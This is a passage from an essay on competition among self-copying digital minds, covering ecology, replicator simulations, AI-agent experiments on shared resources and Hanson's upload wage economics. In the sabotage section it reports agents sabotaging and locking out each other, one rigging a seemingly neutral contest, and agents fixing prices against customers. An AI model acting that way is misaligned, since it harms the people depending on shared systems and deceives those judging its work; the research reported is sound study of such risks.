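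Two of Gause's species coexisted by eating different food. *P. caudatum* died out beside *P. aurelia* because both ate mainly floating bacteria, but Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum* survived beside *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast. The difference in what competitors use can be subtle. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes two kinds of phytoplankton with almost the same R* for phosphorus. They reached the same stable mix from very different starting numbers because they used different parts of the light spectrum. Hardin notes that businesses similarly avoid a stronger rival by selling a slightly different product.

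A fluctuating supply can also preserve competitors by giving each a period of advantage. Lineage A gains on B whenever free input is above 20 units, and B gains on A whenever it is below. A data centre that alternated between glut and shortage might therefore keep both, if the gluts were long enough for A to recover. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that earlier proofs of exclusion assumed that growth rates rise linearly with resources. They dropped that assumption and built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources.

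Competitors can also coexist if they live in separate places. Gause noted that one species may win in one habitat and lose in another, so both survive in the wider region. Two lineages could likewise persist if each were better suited to the chips in a different data centre. If one lineage were better everywhere, distance would protect the other only until the first lineage's copies arrived, and software can be sent quickly. The weaker lineage would then need something to keep those copies out permanently.

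Interference can also help competitors coexist. *Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems* compares models in which two predator species eat the same prey. The two species can settle into a lasting balance if the predators get in each other's way, but not, except in very special cases, if they affect each other only by catching prey. A species whose members mostly obstruct each other slows its own growth as it becomes common, which leaves room for a rarer one.

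### Charities, planners and separate supplies

Imagine two charities run by digital minds. One treats blindness and the other drills wells, and each copies itself to help more people. If they share a donor's processors, they are in exploitative competition, like the vaccine designers and flood forecasters. If they have to rent processors, they also bid up each other's rent, and more of their donors' money goes to the processors' owner. Their aims need not conflict, since both may want to end blindness and thirst. But one charity might still interfere with the other. If the blindness charity were sure that blindness was the more urgent problem, it might reserve processors it did not yet need, to stop the well-drilling charity from using them.

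A planner who rations inputs fairly can prevent bidding and blocking, but whether this also ends competition between lineages depends on what counts as fair. Suppose a planner divides 1,000 units of computing power equally among all the copies in two lineages of 100 copies each. Each copy gets five units. If one lineage then doubles, each of the 300 copies gets about 3.3 units, so the doubled lineage's total rises from 500 to 667 units and the other's falls to 333. Under this rule, a lineage can gain computing power at the other's expense by making more copies. If the planner instead gives each lineage a fixed 500 units, the doubled lineage must divide its share among twice as many copies, and the other loses nothing. Competition then continues only within each lineage.

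Populations that use entirely different inputs do not compete exploitatively, although their aims may still conflict. But inputs that look separate in a data centre may depend on the same resources. Processors and memory modules both need electricity, and their manufacturers both need factories and engineers. Two populations that do not compete this week may therefore compete over a decade, as each pays to expand a different industry. Trade can make them compete sooner. If a lineage with plenty of memory can sell some to buy processors, it can bid against lineages that need no memory.

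### From using an input to blocking it

Scarcity alone guarantees only that when a fixed supply is fully in use, a copy that uses more leaves less for others. It does not guarantee that copies will block one another or that one lineage will eliminate another, which also requires turnover, similar needs and conditions steady enough for small advantages to accumulate.

Unintentional blocking requires only crowding and a shared route to the input. Holdridge and colleagues grew the single-celled animal *Colpidium* for three days with a little food or four times as much, at starting densities from about 26 to 263 cells per millilitre. From the growth rates, they estimated an index of interference, where 0 means purely exploitative competition and −1 means competition entirely through interference. The average index fell from −0.24 in the sparsest populations to −1.03 in the densest. Extra food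 greatly improved growth at low density but made little difference at high density. The researchers did not measure the blocking itself, but they often saw crowded animals collide, and they also saw them form mats on surfaces where bacteria probably gathered.

Agents that jam a scheduling program would be in much the same position as the *Colpidium*. Adding processors would not help until somebody improved the agents' access to them. This kind of interference is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary shortage and no agent has done anything wrong.

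To interfere deliberately, an agent must be able to affect another's access to a resource and have a reason to do so, such as an instruction, a goal or a trait that selection has favoured. It must also gain more than it uses up. An agent that spends two hours of computing time guarding a processor to gain one extra hour on it has lost an hour overall. Scarcity makes interference more worthwhile by raising the value of what an agent can seize, while reliable penalties make it less worthwhile.

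*Resource competition and technological diversity*, which applies the ecological terms to firms, argues that competitors tend to fight over an input they cannot divide but may share a divisible one by using it at different times or places. An hour on a processor is easy to divide, but a supercomputer that must devote all its chips to one task is not. Its users could still take turns or draw lots, so an indivisible input leads to interference only if the users have no procedure they all respect.

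Deliberate interference may not require hostility or an immediate shortage. Suppose two friendly lineages share 1,000 processors, and each needs 400 on a normal day and 600 on a busy one. There are usually enough for both, but each worries that the other will have a busy day first. As a precaution, the first lineage reserves 600 processors every morning, which leaves 400 for the second. When the second has a busy day and the first does not, the second is 200 processors short while 200 reserved ones sit idle. The second then has good reason to reserve 600 before the first does.

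## What experiments with digital replicators and AI agents show

Experiments have tested parts of the six-step argument but not the whole, because nobody has yet let capable AI agents copy themselves freely on a fixed supply of hardware. Simple self-copying programs multiply until they run out of room, but they cannot foresee a shortage or agree to avoid one. AI agents (language models that take actions as well as write text) can do both, but in the experiments on shared resources, researchers set the number of agents. The simple programs therefore provide better evidence on how copying displaces rivals, while the agents provide better evidence on whether foresight prevents this.

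### Programs that compete for memory

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself, and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer with a fixed amount of memory. When memory filled up, the system deleted old programs to make room. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the descendants competed for processor time and memory, and how mutations made them increasingly varied. Some became parasites, which had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They were quicker to copy because they had less code. But a parasite could not multiply without hosts, so it could not displace them completely.

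Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives programs extra processor time when they complete certain calculations. In 2002 Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria made each of these calculations draw on its own limited resource, so the reward shrank as more programs performed the same one. Several types of program then coexisted by specialising in different calculations, much as ecological theory predicts when different resources limit different competitors. In 2004 Chow and colleagues varied how fast the resources arrived and found the greatest variety of programs at intermediate rates. Specialising reduced competition between the programs but did not end it, because they all still needed memory.

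Tierra and Avida start with a hand-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In every round, their system joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, then split it back into two strings. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had emerged and taken over in 40% of runs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this work with Nils Aall Barricelli's simulations from the 1950s, which also produced self-copying patterns that nobody had designed.

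None of these programs had a goal or a score to maximise. They competed for space from the first copy, because the number of strings never changed and a program could copy itself only by overwriting its partner.

A program that doubles in number every round can fill a soup of 131,072 programs in 17 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran a version on a grid, where programs could meet only their near neighbours. Replicators spread outwards as a wave and took time proportional to the width of the grid. Distance slows a takeover here for the same reason it slows expansion into space. It also helped different replicators survive. In one grid experiment with another programming language, a single replicator covered the whole area, then split into several slightly different ones, and after 20,000 more steps none had eliminated the others.

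The first replicator to appear in a soup of programs did not always take over. A single working replicator placed in a random soup took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, since other programs or mutations could destroy it while it was still rare. In a run traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared after about 2,355 rounds, but a later family of replicators took over the soup.

The Google team behind this work no longer credits interaction between programs for the origin of replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, found that chance produces them at least as well. The first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs when programs interacted, but after only about 94,000 when the researchers generated random strings from a well-chosen mix of instructions. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because they must write into other programs'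 memory. When the researchers limited how far programs could combine copied fragments, replicators still emerged but did not take over. A system may therefore be able to tolerate the occasional replicator if it restricts how programs copy.

### Stealing energy from a neighbour

Running a program costs nothing in that soup, so space is the only input worth competing for. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added energy. Each of their 16,384 programs receives 24 units per round and spends one on every instruction. A compact replicator needs about 11 units to copy itself. A program can also steal energy from its partner, but it receives only 80% of what the partner loses. If each theft takes 16 units, a program that copies itself once gains or loses the following amounts in a round:

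| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program ends the round with more energy if it steals, whatever its partner does. But two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In simple models of it, programs that steal usually take over when partners meet at random and have no memory.

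Stealing remained rare in the main simulations. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the energy that two thieves waste, which slows them both and exposes them to fatal errors before they finish copying. In their account, programs that do not steal build up reserves, run faster and can overwrite a thief while it is still running.

This result depends on the details of the simulation. In a version where theft was easier to evolve, thieves made up between 17% and 21% of the population on average, whether they received 25% or 95% of the energy they took. In a simpler model, the outcome depended on the order of events. Thieves took over if programs could use newly stolen energy to win the chance to copy themselves, but programs that did not steal took over if that chance depended on the energy they had before they met.

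When some locations received more energy than others, populations that mixed freely collapsed into simple programs with little energy. Where programs met only their neighbours, efficient replicators evolved in the richer areas and later spread to the poorer ones. In another version, programs could gain energy by doing sums. They solved more sums when free energy was scarcer, and came to favour a joint task, which rewarded both partners, over a solo one.

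Jha and colleagues describe programs that do not steal their partners' energy as cooperative, but acknowledge that these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners' code. The programs also never approach the subsistence level, because the simulation gives each one about twice the energy it needs to copy itself. It also fixes the number of programs, so further copying cannot reduce the energy per program. The experiment is good evidence that replicators can evolve to avoid wasteful interference without foresight, but it cannot show whether they would still do so with barely enough energy to survive.

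### Language models that reproduce

The experiment in which sterile mutants wiped out one of Hintze's populations was part of a larger study of whether language models can evolve. Most of the experiments used tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model generated a text used to train its offspring, and errors in the text acted as mutations. Most mutations were fatal, but harmless ones could persist. All 20 children of one mutant inherited its altered word, and one of those children passed it to all 20 of its own.

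Hintze then tested whether selection could improve a poor replicator. A population of 100 models competed for 100 places in the next generation, and each model had the same amount of computation to use for its own training and its offspring. A model that needed less computation to train could produce more offspring, and one that copied itself accurately had more offspring that worked. In three of the early generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. After 16 generations, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. All 88 working models in the last generation carried the same two mutations, so one lineage had displaced all the others.

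The population that died out had the same ancestor, but Hintze selected it for speed alone, so its extinction was due more to the rule for allocating places than to scarcity. A data centre that always gave free processors to whichever program finished fastest could similarly favour programs that finish quickly because they do nothing useful.

Selection for copying with less computation also had side effects. In a single lineage that Hintze bred for accuracy and low computation, the computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The models lost their attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another, because they could copy themselves without it. A short story in their inherited text gradually lost words and meaning. In another lineage, which carried 100 facts that did not affect selection, 26 had mutated after 300 steps, and the model could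 answer questions about only 84. A digital population under strong pressure to copy itself with little computation might likewise lose abilities that use computing power but do not help it multiply.

In another experiment, models passed their parameters directly to their offspring, with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, but 12 populations independently evolved a change that switched mutation off, making every later child identical to its parent. Exact copying spread because it produced no children with fatal defects. Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out. Exact copying also stops a lineage from evolving further, which could affect how long any restraint in it lasts.

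Breeding the kind of model that people use is much harder. Hintze trained a new copy of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ready-made language models, on text that the original generated. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the copy had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. These limits don't apply to ordinary copying, because an operator can duplicate the file that holds a model's parameters.

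### Agents that overload a shared supply

AI agents can overload a shared resource, although they might do better than these replicators because they can reason about a shortage before it arrives. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The agents blocked each other unintentionally.

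Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the agents' similarity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so many of them make the same mistake at once. When 30 agents set out to build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, compared AI agents with random coin tossing. In their main comparison, four agents that cannot communicate each decide every round whether to request a unit from a supply of two. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit when there is enough for everyone who asked, or holds back when there is not. Otherwise it loses a point. If all four tossed coins, three or more would ask in 31.25% of rounds and overload the supply. Smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%.

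The gap between larger and smaller models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 43 runs also differed in the personalities that the researchers assigned to the agents and in how they added randomness. Personality had a large effect. When three agents shared one unit, a group instructed to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, while a group of optimists did so in 89%. The results show that greater ability does not guarantee better coordination, but they do not show that it makes coordination worse.

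Mori and Johnson also used statistical analysis to sort 154 agents into three types by behaviour. Nearly half asked for a unit in about 85% of rounds but rarely got one, because too many others were asking. About a quarter asked in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. The remaining agents asked in about 59% of rounds and succeeded much more often. The paper calls these types tribes, but the agents did not form alliances or know who the other players were.

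In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the supply shared by seven agents from one to six units. The agents were built on small models from the generation of GPT-2. The simplest population requested units at random, at a rate that matched the supply. It caused the fewest overloads when there were units for fewer than about half the agents. With more units available, a mixture of different models that adapted to past results did better and almost eliminated overloads.

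Johnson then added a rule that let agents join others with similar habits. They usually formed two groups of three, leaving one agent out. With only two units available, grouping reduced the overload rate by about 12 percentage points, because demand varies less when three agents act together than when all seven do. When units were plentiful, grouping made overloads slightly more common. Johnson wrote the rules for joining and leaving groups, so the experiment does not show that agents would form groups on their own.

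Johnson also reports that some agents scored well while the system failed. With one unit for seven agents, the supply overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents in the most successful category won 84% of the time. But the scoring counts it as a win when an agent holds back during an overload and goes without the resource. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, roughly nine in ten of those wins must have come from holding back.

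### Supplies that renew themselves

In the request games, overuse in one round does not reduce the supply in the next, but in a fishery it does. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If they take 60, the lake falls to 40 and recovers to only 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which doubles to 40, too few for a third catch of 60.

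Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most models never kept the resource going for a full year. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined a group of four, the success rate fell to 33.3%. The lake could have fed all five agents indefinitely, so the failures had little to do with unavoidable shortage. These models are now old.

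Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which sharing breaks down. Four copies of one model draw electricity from a reserve that renews itself fastest when half full. Meeting their full demand takes 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. Each copy has instructions to keep its own electricity service running and a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The copies cannot communicate.

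When the reserve could renew 11 or 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, copies of all three models tested kept it near or above its most productive level. When it could renew only 10 or 9.17, they overdrew it. In the scarcest version, the reserve averaged between 39% and 58% below its most productive level over 24 rounds. Overdrawing began roughly where the six-step argument implies it would, when demand exceeds what the supply can provide.

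The agents could have avoided this depletion, though, by switching off flexible equipment or putting more of their own daytime surplus into the reserve. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would preserve it if they valued each round 5% less than the one before. If they valued each round 10% less, they would run it down about as far as the agents did, or a little further. So the agents behaved as if they were impatient, although the damage fell on the same agents a few rounds later.

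Restraint cannot save everyone when there is too little for all to survive. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extends GovSim to include this case. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round, and an agent that runs out of savings drops out permanently. The agents can write laws, vote on them and have the simulation enforce them. Laws can limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

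When the lake could sustain a catch of 50 units, well above the 35 that the agents needed, the power to make laws raised the proportion of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%. Even this gain is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28. Its carrying capacity is then four agents, one fewer than the population. The results, from 40 runs of each arrangement, were:

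| Arrangement on the shrinking lake | Runs that lasted without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Laws chosen by one agent | 15% |
| Majority vote, with more time to reason | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |

The agents often recognized what would save the group but would not vote for it. Across all versions of the lake, about one in six proposals would have expelled an agent identified on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed. The ballot's wording had a large effect. When Rehm showed agents the same expulsion law in different forms, they approved it in 8% of votes if the preview named the agent who would go immediately, and in 55% if the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

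All 11 groups that succeeded with extra reasoning expelled members, whereas 10 of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five agents and used the reserve to cover the shortfall. At the lake's final size, that shortfall is seven units a round, so 100 units would cover it for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Rehm's groups had to deal with a population that was too large, but they never had to stop it from growing. If the agents could have copied themselves, a single extra member would have doubled the shortfall and halved the time the treasury lasted.

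### Sabotage, truces and price-fixing

Anthropic tested a more direct conflict by giving three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and the outcomes varied widely. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although some truces came only after one agent had won by force. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up their tasks. In one, the agent that proposed the contest had looked for a test that seemed neutral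 but that its own version would probably win.

Only one version could replace the original software, so more hardware would not have settled this dispute. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do when short of processors, which they could divide. It does show that copies of one model can still fight when their instructions conflict, and that some models can end such a fight without human help.

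Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, rather than undercutting one another as Bertrand's reasoning predicts. Sellers without a private channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

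This is a form of restraint, and it held because Anthropic fixed the number of sellers. If owners could start another copy whenever prices were high, the group would have to persuade every newcomer to keep prices high, and any one newcomer could take the group's customers by charging slightly less.

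## Why copying minds could drive wages down to subsistence

Sellers can keep a price high as long as new sellers can't easily enter the market. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers a labour market in which anyone with a loan and a willing upload can add a worker by copying the upload. Hanson concludes that wages would fall to the lowest level at which some capable upload still finds copies worth making, and then probably further. His argument doesn't depend on employers being cruel or uploads wanting many copies of themselves.

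### A contract lawyer who copies herself

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't particularly want more people like herself, but someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn. So there is some minimum income for the copy at which she would agree.

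If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware, so nobody needs savings to make one. The copy already knows contract law, so it can start work at once and repay the loan from its wages. Lenders can keep funding more copies in this way until the wage has fallen to her minimum.

The following numbers are invented. Running one upload costs $10,000 a year, including repayments on its hardware. There are 10,000 human contract lawyers, who earn $100,000 each. Whenever the wage halves, clients hire four times as many. Three uploads are good at the work. Ann makes copies while the wage is above $50,000, Bea while it is above $25,000, and Cal while it is above $12,500.

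| Yearly wage | Lawyers hired | Total pay | Who still makes copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | $1 billion | Ann, Bea and Cal |
| $50,000 | 40,000 | $2 billion | Bea and Cal |
| $25,000 | 160,000 | $4 billion | Cal |
| $12,500 | 640,000 | $8 billion | nobody |

Ann's reluctance doesn't protect her wage, because Bea and Cal keep making copies. By the time the wage reaches $12,500, most of the lawyers are copies of Cal, and many of the original 10,000 have lost their jobs even though the profession has grown 64-fold. Ann's copies could retrain for another trade, but so could Cal's. Hanson expects lenders to pay for copies to train in any profession whose wage would cover the cost of training.

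If Cal had refused to make copies, the wage would have stopped at $25,000. The wage therefore depends on the least demanding of the capable uploads, and hardly at all on what the typical one prefers. Hanson's argument requires only a few uploads like Cal, just enough that they can't all agree to keep wages up.

Copying reaches what Hanson calls a values limit when no capable upload finds another copy worth making. He doubted that this limit would last, because uploads who accept less make more copies, and their attitudes gradually become the norm. The final limit is subsistence, where a lower standard of living would reduce an upload's output so much that it could no longer cover its costs. Even then, Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. They would lose only the "frills", because rest that makes a worker more productive pays for itself.

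### What an upload's wage has to cover

To subsist, an upload needs processors, energy, cooling, communications and space for the machines, just as a human needs food and shelter. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of uploads (or "ems"), Hanson (2016) expects ems that use reversible computers to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling.

An upload could not make up for low pay by running more slowly, because its output would fall about as much as its running costs. Hanson's 1994 essay therefore measures wages per unit of work rather than per hour.

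Hanson told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would cover the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that type of job. Copying makes the training share tiny. If it cost $1 million to train a lawyer, each of 100 copies would have to recover $10,000, but each of 640,000 copies less than $2.

Highly skilled uploads would therefore earn little more than unskilled ones. Hanson uses lawyers and janitors as an example, in a passage quoted by his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, on the economics website Econlib. Employers now hire fewer lawyers partly because lawyers cost more. If both cost about the same, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

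It is less clear how close wages would come to subsistence. *The Age of Em* puts almost all of them within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and there are 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. For the lawyers, that could mean anything up to $40,000. In his 2016 review of the book, Peter McCluskey asks whether Hanson means 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thinks he is hinting at 50%. At 50% above subsistence, a year's wages would pay for an upload to run for an extra six months without working, compared with less than four days at 1%.

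### More output, less for each mind

The lawyers' total pay rises eightfold while each lawyer's falls by seven-eighths. That depends on how many more lawyers clients hire when the price drops. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in a model of the whole economy:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Y is total output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, both human workers (H) and machine minds (U). M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. Hanson sets labour's exponent, α, at 0.25, so 10% more labour raises output by only about 2.4%, and each extra worker adds less than the last unless the other inputs grow too.

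Ordinary computers complement labour in this model. A lawyer with a good computer produces more, so better computers raise wages. A machine mind that does the lawyer's whole job replaces labour. At first such minds cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine minds until a mind earns no more than an ordinary computer costing the same. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

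Hanson calculates that if computer prices halved every two years, the economy would go from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. Growth would speed up because factories could produce workers and because fast-improving computers would do a larger share of the work. But the number of workers would double about every ten months. After six years, output would have grown 15-fold and the number of workers nearly 120-fold, so output per worker would have fallen to an eighth of its initial level.

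By then, the computer that runs a mind also costs an eighth as much, so the mind's wage buys less steel and housing but the same amount of processing time. McCluskey similarly points out that one could equally describe uploads as rich people with high living expenses. Under either description, none of them can afford a longer or faster life, even though the economy is 15 times larger.

The model assumes that the population of machine minds grows as fast as employers' demand for labour. Its results therefore show what would follow if only cost limited copying, and aren't evidence that owners or uploads would behave this way. Hanson argued that such fast growth was plausible by projecting from economic history. His median date for the speed-up was around 2025, though he warned that the date was very uncertain. The world economy isn't yet doubling every year or two.

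### Could uploads keep wages up?

A lineage might limit its own numbers for profit. Hanson suggested in 1994 that families of copies might centralise their decisions about copying so they could charge enough to recover the cost of training. Suppose Cal's lineage were the only one able to draft contracts. With 640,000 copies, each would earn $12,500 a year, exactly what Cal requires. With only 160,000 copies, the wage would be $25,000 and the lineage would have a surplus of $2 billion a year, the largest possible at any size.

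But if Dan can do the same work and would also accept $12,500, Dan can undercut Cal, and the $2 billion gradually disappears. A newcomer could have undercut the price-fixing sellers in Anthropic's experiment in the same way. The two lineages could agree to share the market, but they would have to include every other capable upload. *The Age of Em* predicts that most wages will go to about 1,000 lineages, which is a large number to include in a price agreement.

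A legal minimum wage would also require a limit on the number of copies. At a minimum of $50,000, clients would hire 40,000 lawyers, and any further copies would have no work. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson adds that high wages would tempt people to run stolen copies in secret. If an upload costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, a thief gains $90 from each hidden copy. He compares this with sixteenth-century Russia, where newly available land made labour scarce, and landowners bound peasants to their estates to avoid paying them more. Theft is a real drawback of high wages, but Hanson's remedy is to let wages fall to near subsistence so that stolen copies earn thieves little profit. Better computer security would be a less drastic way to deter them.

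Wages might also fall slowly. In his 1994 essay, Hanson notes that people learn most jobs by watching colleagues, that offices and machines run at human speed, and that early uploads would lack ordinary bodies. These obstacles would slow the hiring of uploads, but that would only give the rest of the economy longer to grow before wages reach subsistence. A million copies of one person might also run short of fresh ideas, which could protect wages in a few creative trades for longer.

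In a comment on Caplan's 2016 Econlib review, Bill Woolsey asked what all these uploads would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for uploads means computers, energy, cooling and the like. Woolsey later asked why the people in charge would spend resources simply to increase the number of uploads. In the 1994 argument, lenders fund copying to earn interest, but they have this reason only while wages exceed the cost of running a copy. If lenders had a better use for their money, copying would stop sooner and leave uploads above subsistence.

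### Caplan's criticisms

Caplan accepts much of the wage argument. On Econlib (2011), he summed up a conversation with Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer. Humans would live well because they own land, capital and machines, while the machines would earn only subsistence. Caplan's later criticisms of *The Age of Em* concern how fast the economy would grow and how its owners would treat the uploads.

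Hanson chose a doubling time of one month for the upload economy, partly because today's factories could make equipment equal to their own in one to three months. Caplan called this his "single craziest claim", since zoning rules, scarce natural resources or any essential task that uploads did badly could slow growth. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that those obstacles were eventually overcome. Caplan replied in a second Econlib post that monthly doubling means overcoming ever more obstacles at an ever faster rate.

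Caplan has the stronger argument here, because being able to copy a factory's machines quickly does not show that a whole economy can double as fast. But slower growth would not keep uploads above subsistence. If new factories and power stations take years to build while minds can be copied quickly, wages still fall, and output rises by less. If computers are the bottleneck, they become expensive to rent, and an upload needs a higher wage just to keep running.

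His other main criticism is that employers would choose whom to copy, and he suggests they would pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of uploads to be effectively slaves. An owner could run a few dozen copies under extreme threats, see how much they achieved, and punish any later copy that did less. Caplan argues that employers rarely use pain today because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did not have that option, worked fast out of fear.

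Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* and came to a different view. Owners used pain mainly for simple work such as rowing or picking cotton, and tended to give slaves with complex jobs more freedom and some income of their own. Low wages would also leave an owner little to gain. At a wage of $12,500 a year, someone who enslaved one of Cal's copies and paid only its running costs would make $2,500, minus the cost of guarding it. McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, added that an owner who checked on fast uploads once a day would leave them unsupervised for three or four years of their own time between checks.

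Hanson's reasoning about profit is sound, but it applies only to an upload that would otherwise be free. If the law treats uploads as property from the start, even a small profit gives their owners a reason to keep them. Whether free or owned, an upload ends up with little more than its running costs. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan says the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong if employers copy docile people and enslave them. That would change living conditions at subsistence more than it would change the wage.

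### Whether labour would stay scarce

Wages depend on how much labour there is compared with everything it works with. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He adds land, W, to labour and capital:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

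The wage equals the output that one more worker adds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that technology stands still:

| What grows a thousandfold | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour only | 6% |
| Labour and capital | 50% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% |

Wages collapse if AI workers multiply much faster than capital such as factories and railways. If capital keeps up, the shortage of land still lowers wages, but only by half. Technology that doubled productivity would offset that loss. Barnett thinks innovation by AI workers may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives.

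He does not expect this to last, because productivity cannot keep growing for thousands of years, any more than the economy in Karnofsky's calculation could. Once innovation slows, adding workers to the same land and energy must lower wages. In a purely human economy, Malthus's positive check would keep wages from staying below the cost of the food people need. AI workers could run on less energy than a human needs, so wages could fall further. Barnett puts the chance that human wages drop below human subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are his personal guesses, and they cover only wages, not other income people may have.

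Many economists reply that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some work, meaning that they would give up less by doing it than an AI would. Barnett accepts that both sides would gain from trade, but points out that this does not guarantee a wage that buys enough food.

Two weeks later, Philip Trammell (2025) argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that we cannot tell from theory alone whether full automation would lower wages. Adding robots to an economy is much like adding people, and if equipment grows in step, wages need not change. Wages fall if robots are cheap compared with the equipment that workers use, and rise if robots are expensive. Trammell thinks crowding on natural resources has only a weak effect at present, because a small share of total income goes to those resources. Barnett's argument depends on that share mattering much more in the long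 run.

Their disagreement matters more to humans than to digital minds. If robots can do everything workers can, investors who are free to build more will do so until each robot earns only the normal return on the capital it contains. A digital mind that had to rent its hardware would then pay its whole wage in rent, however much food that wage could buy. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result for human workers, whose wages end up at the value of the computing resources needed to do their work. Minds that owned their hardware or other capital would have more to live on.

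Some historical evidence supports optimism about automation. Kausik (2026) estimates that the falling share of income paid to labour accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Automation reduced labour's share, but output grew enough to raise pay. However, machines in that period took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest.

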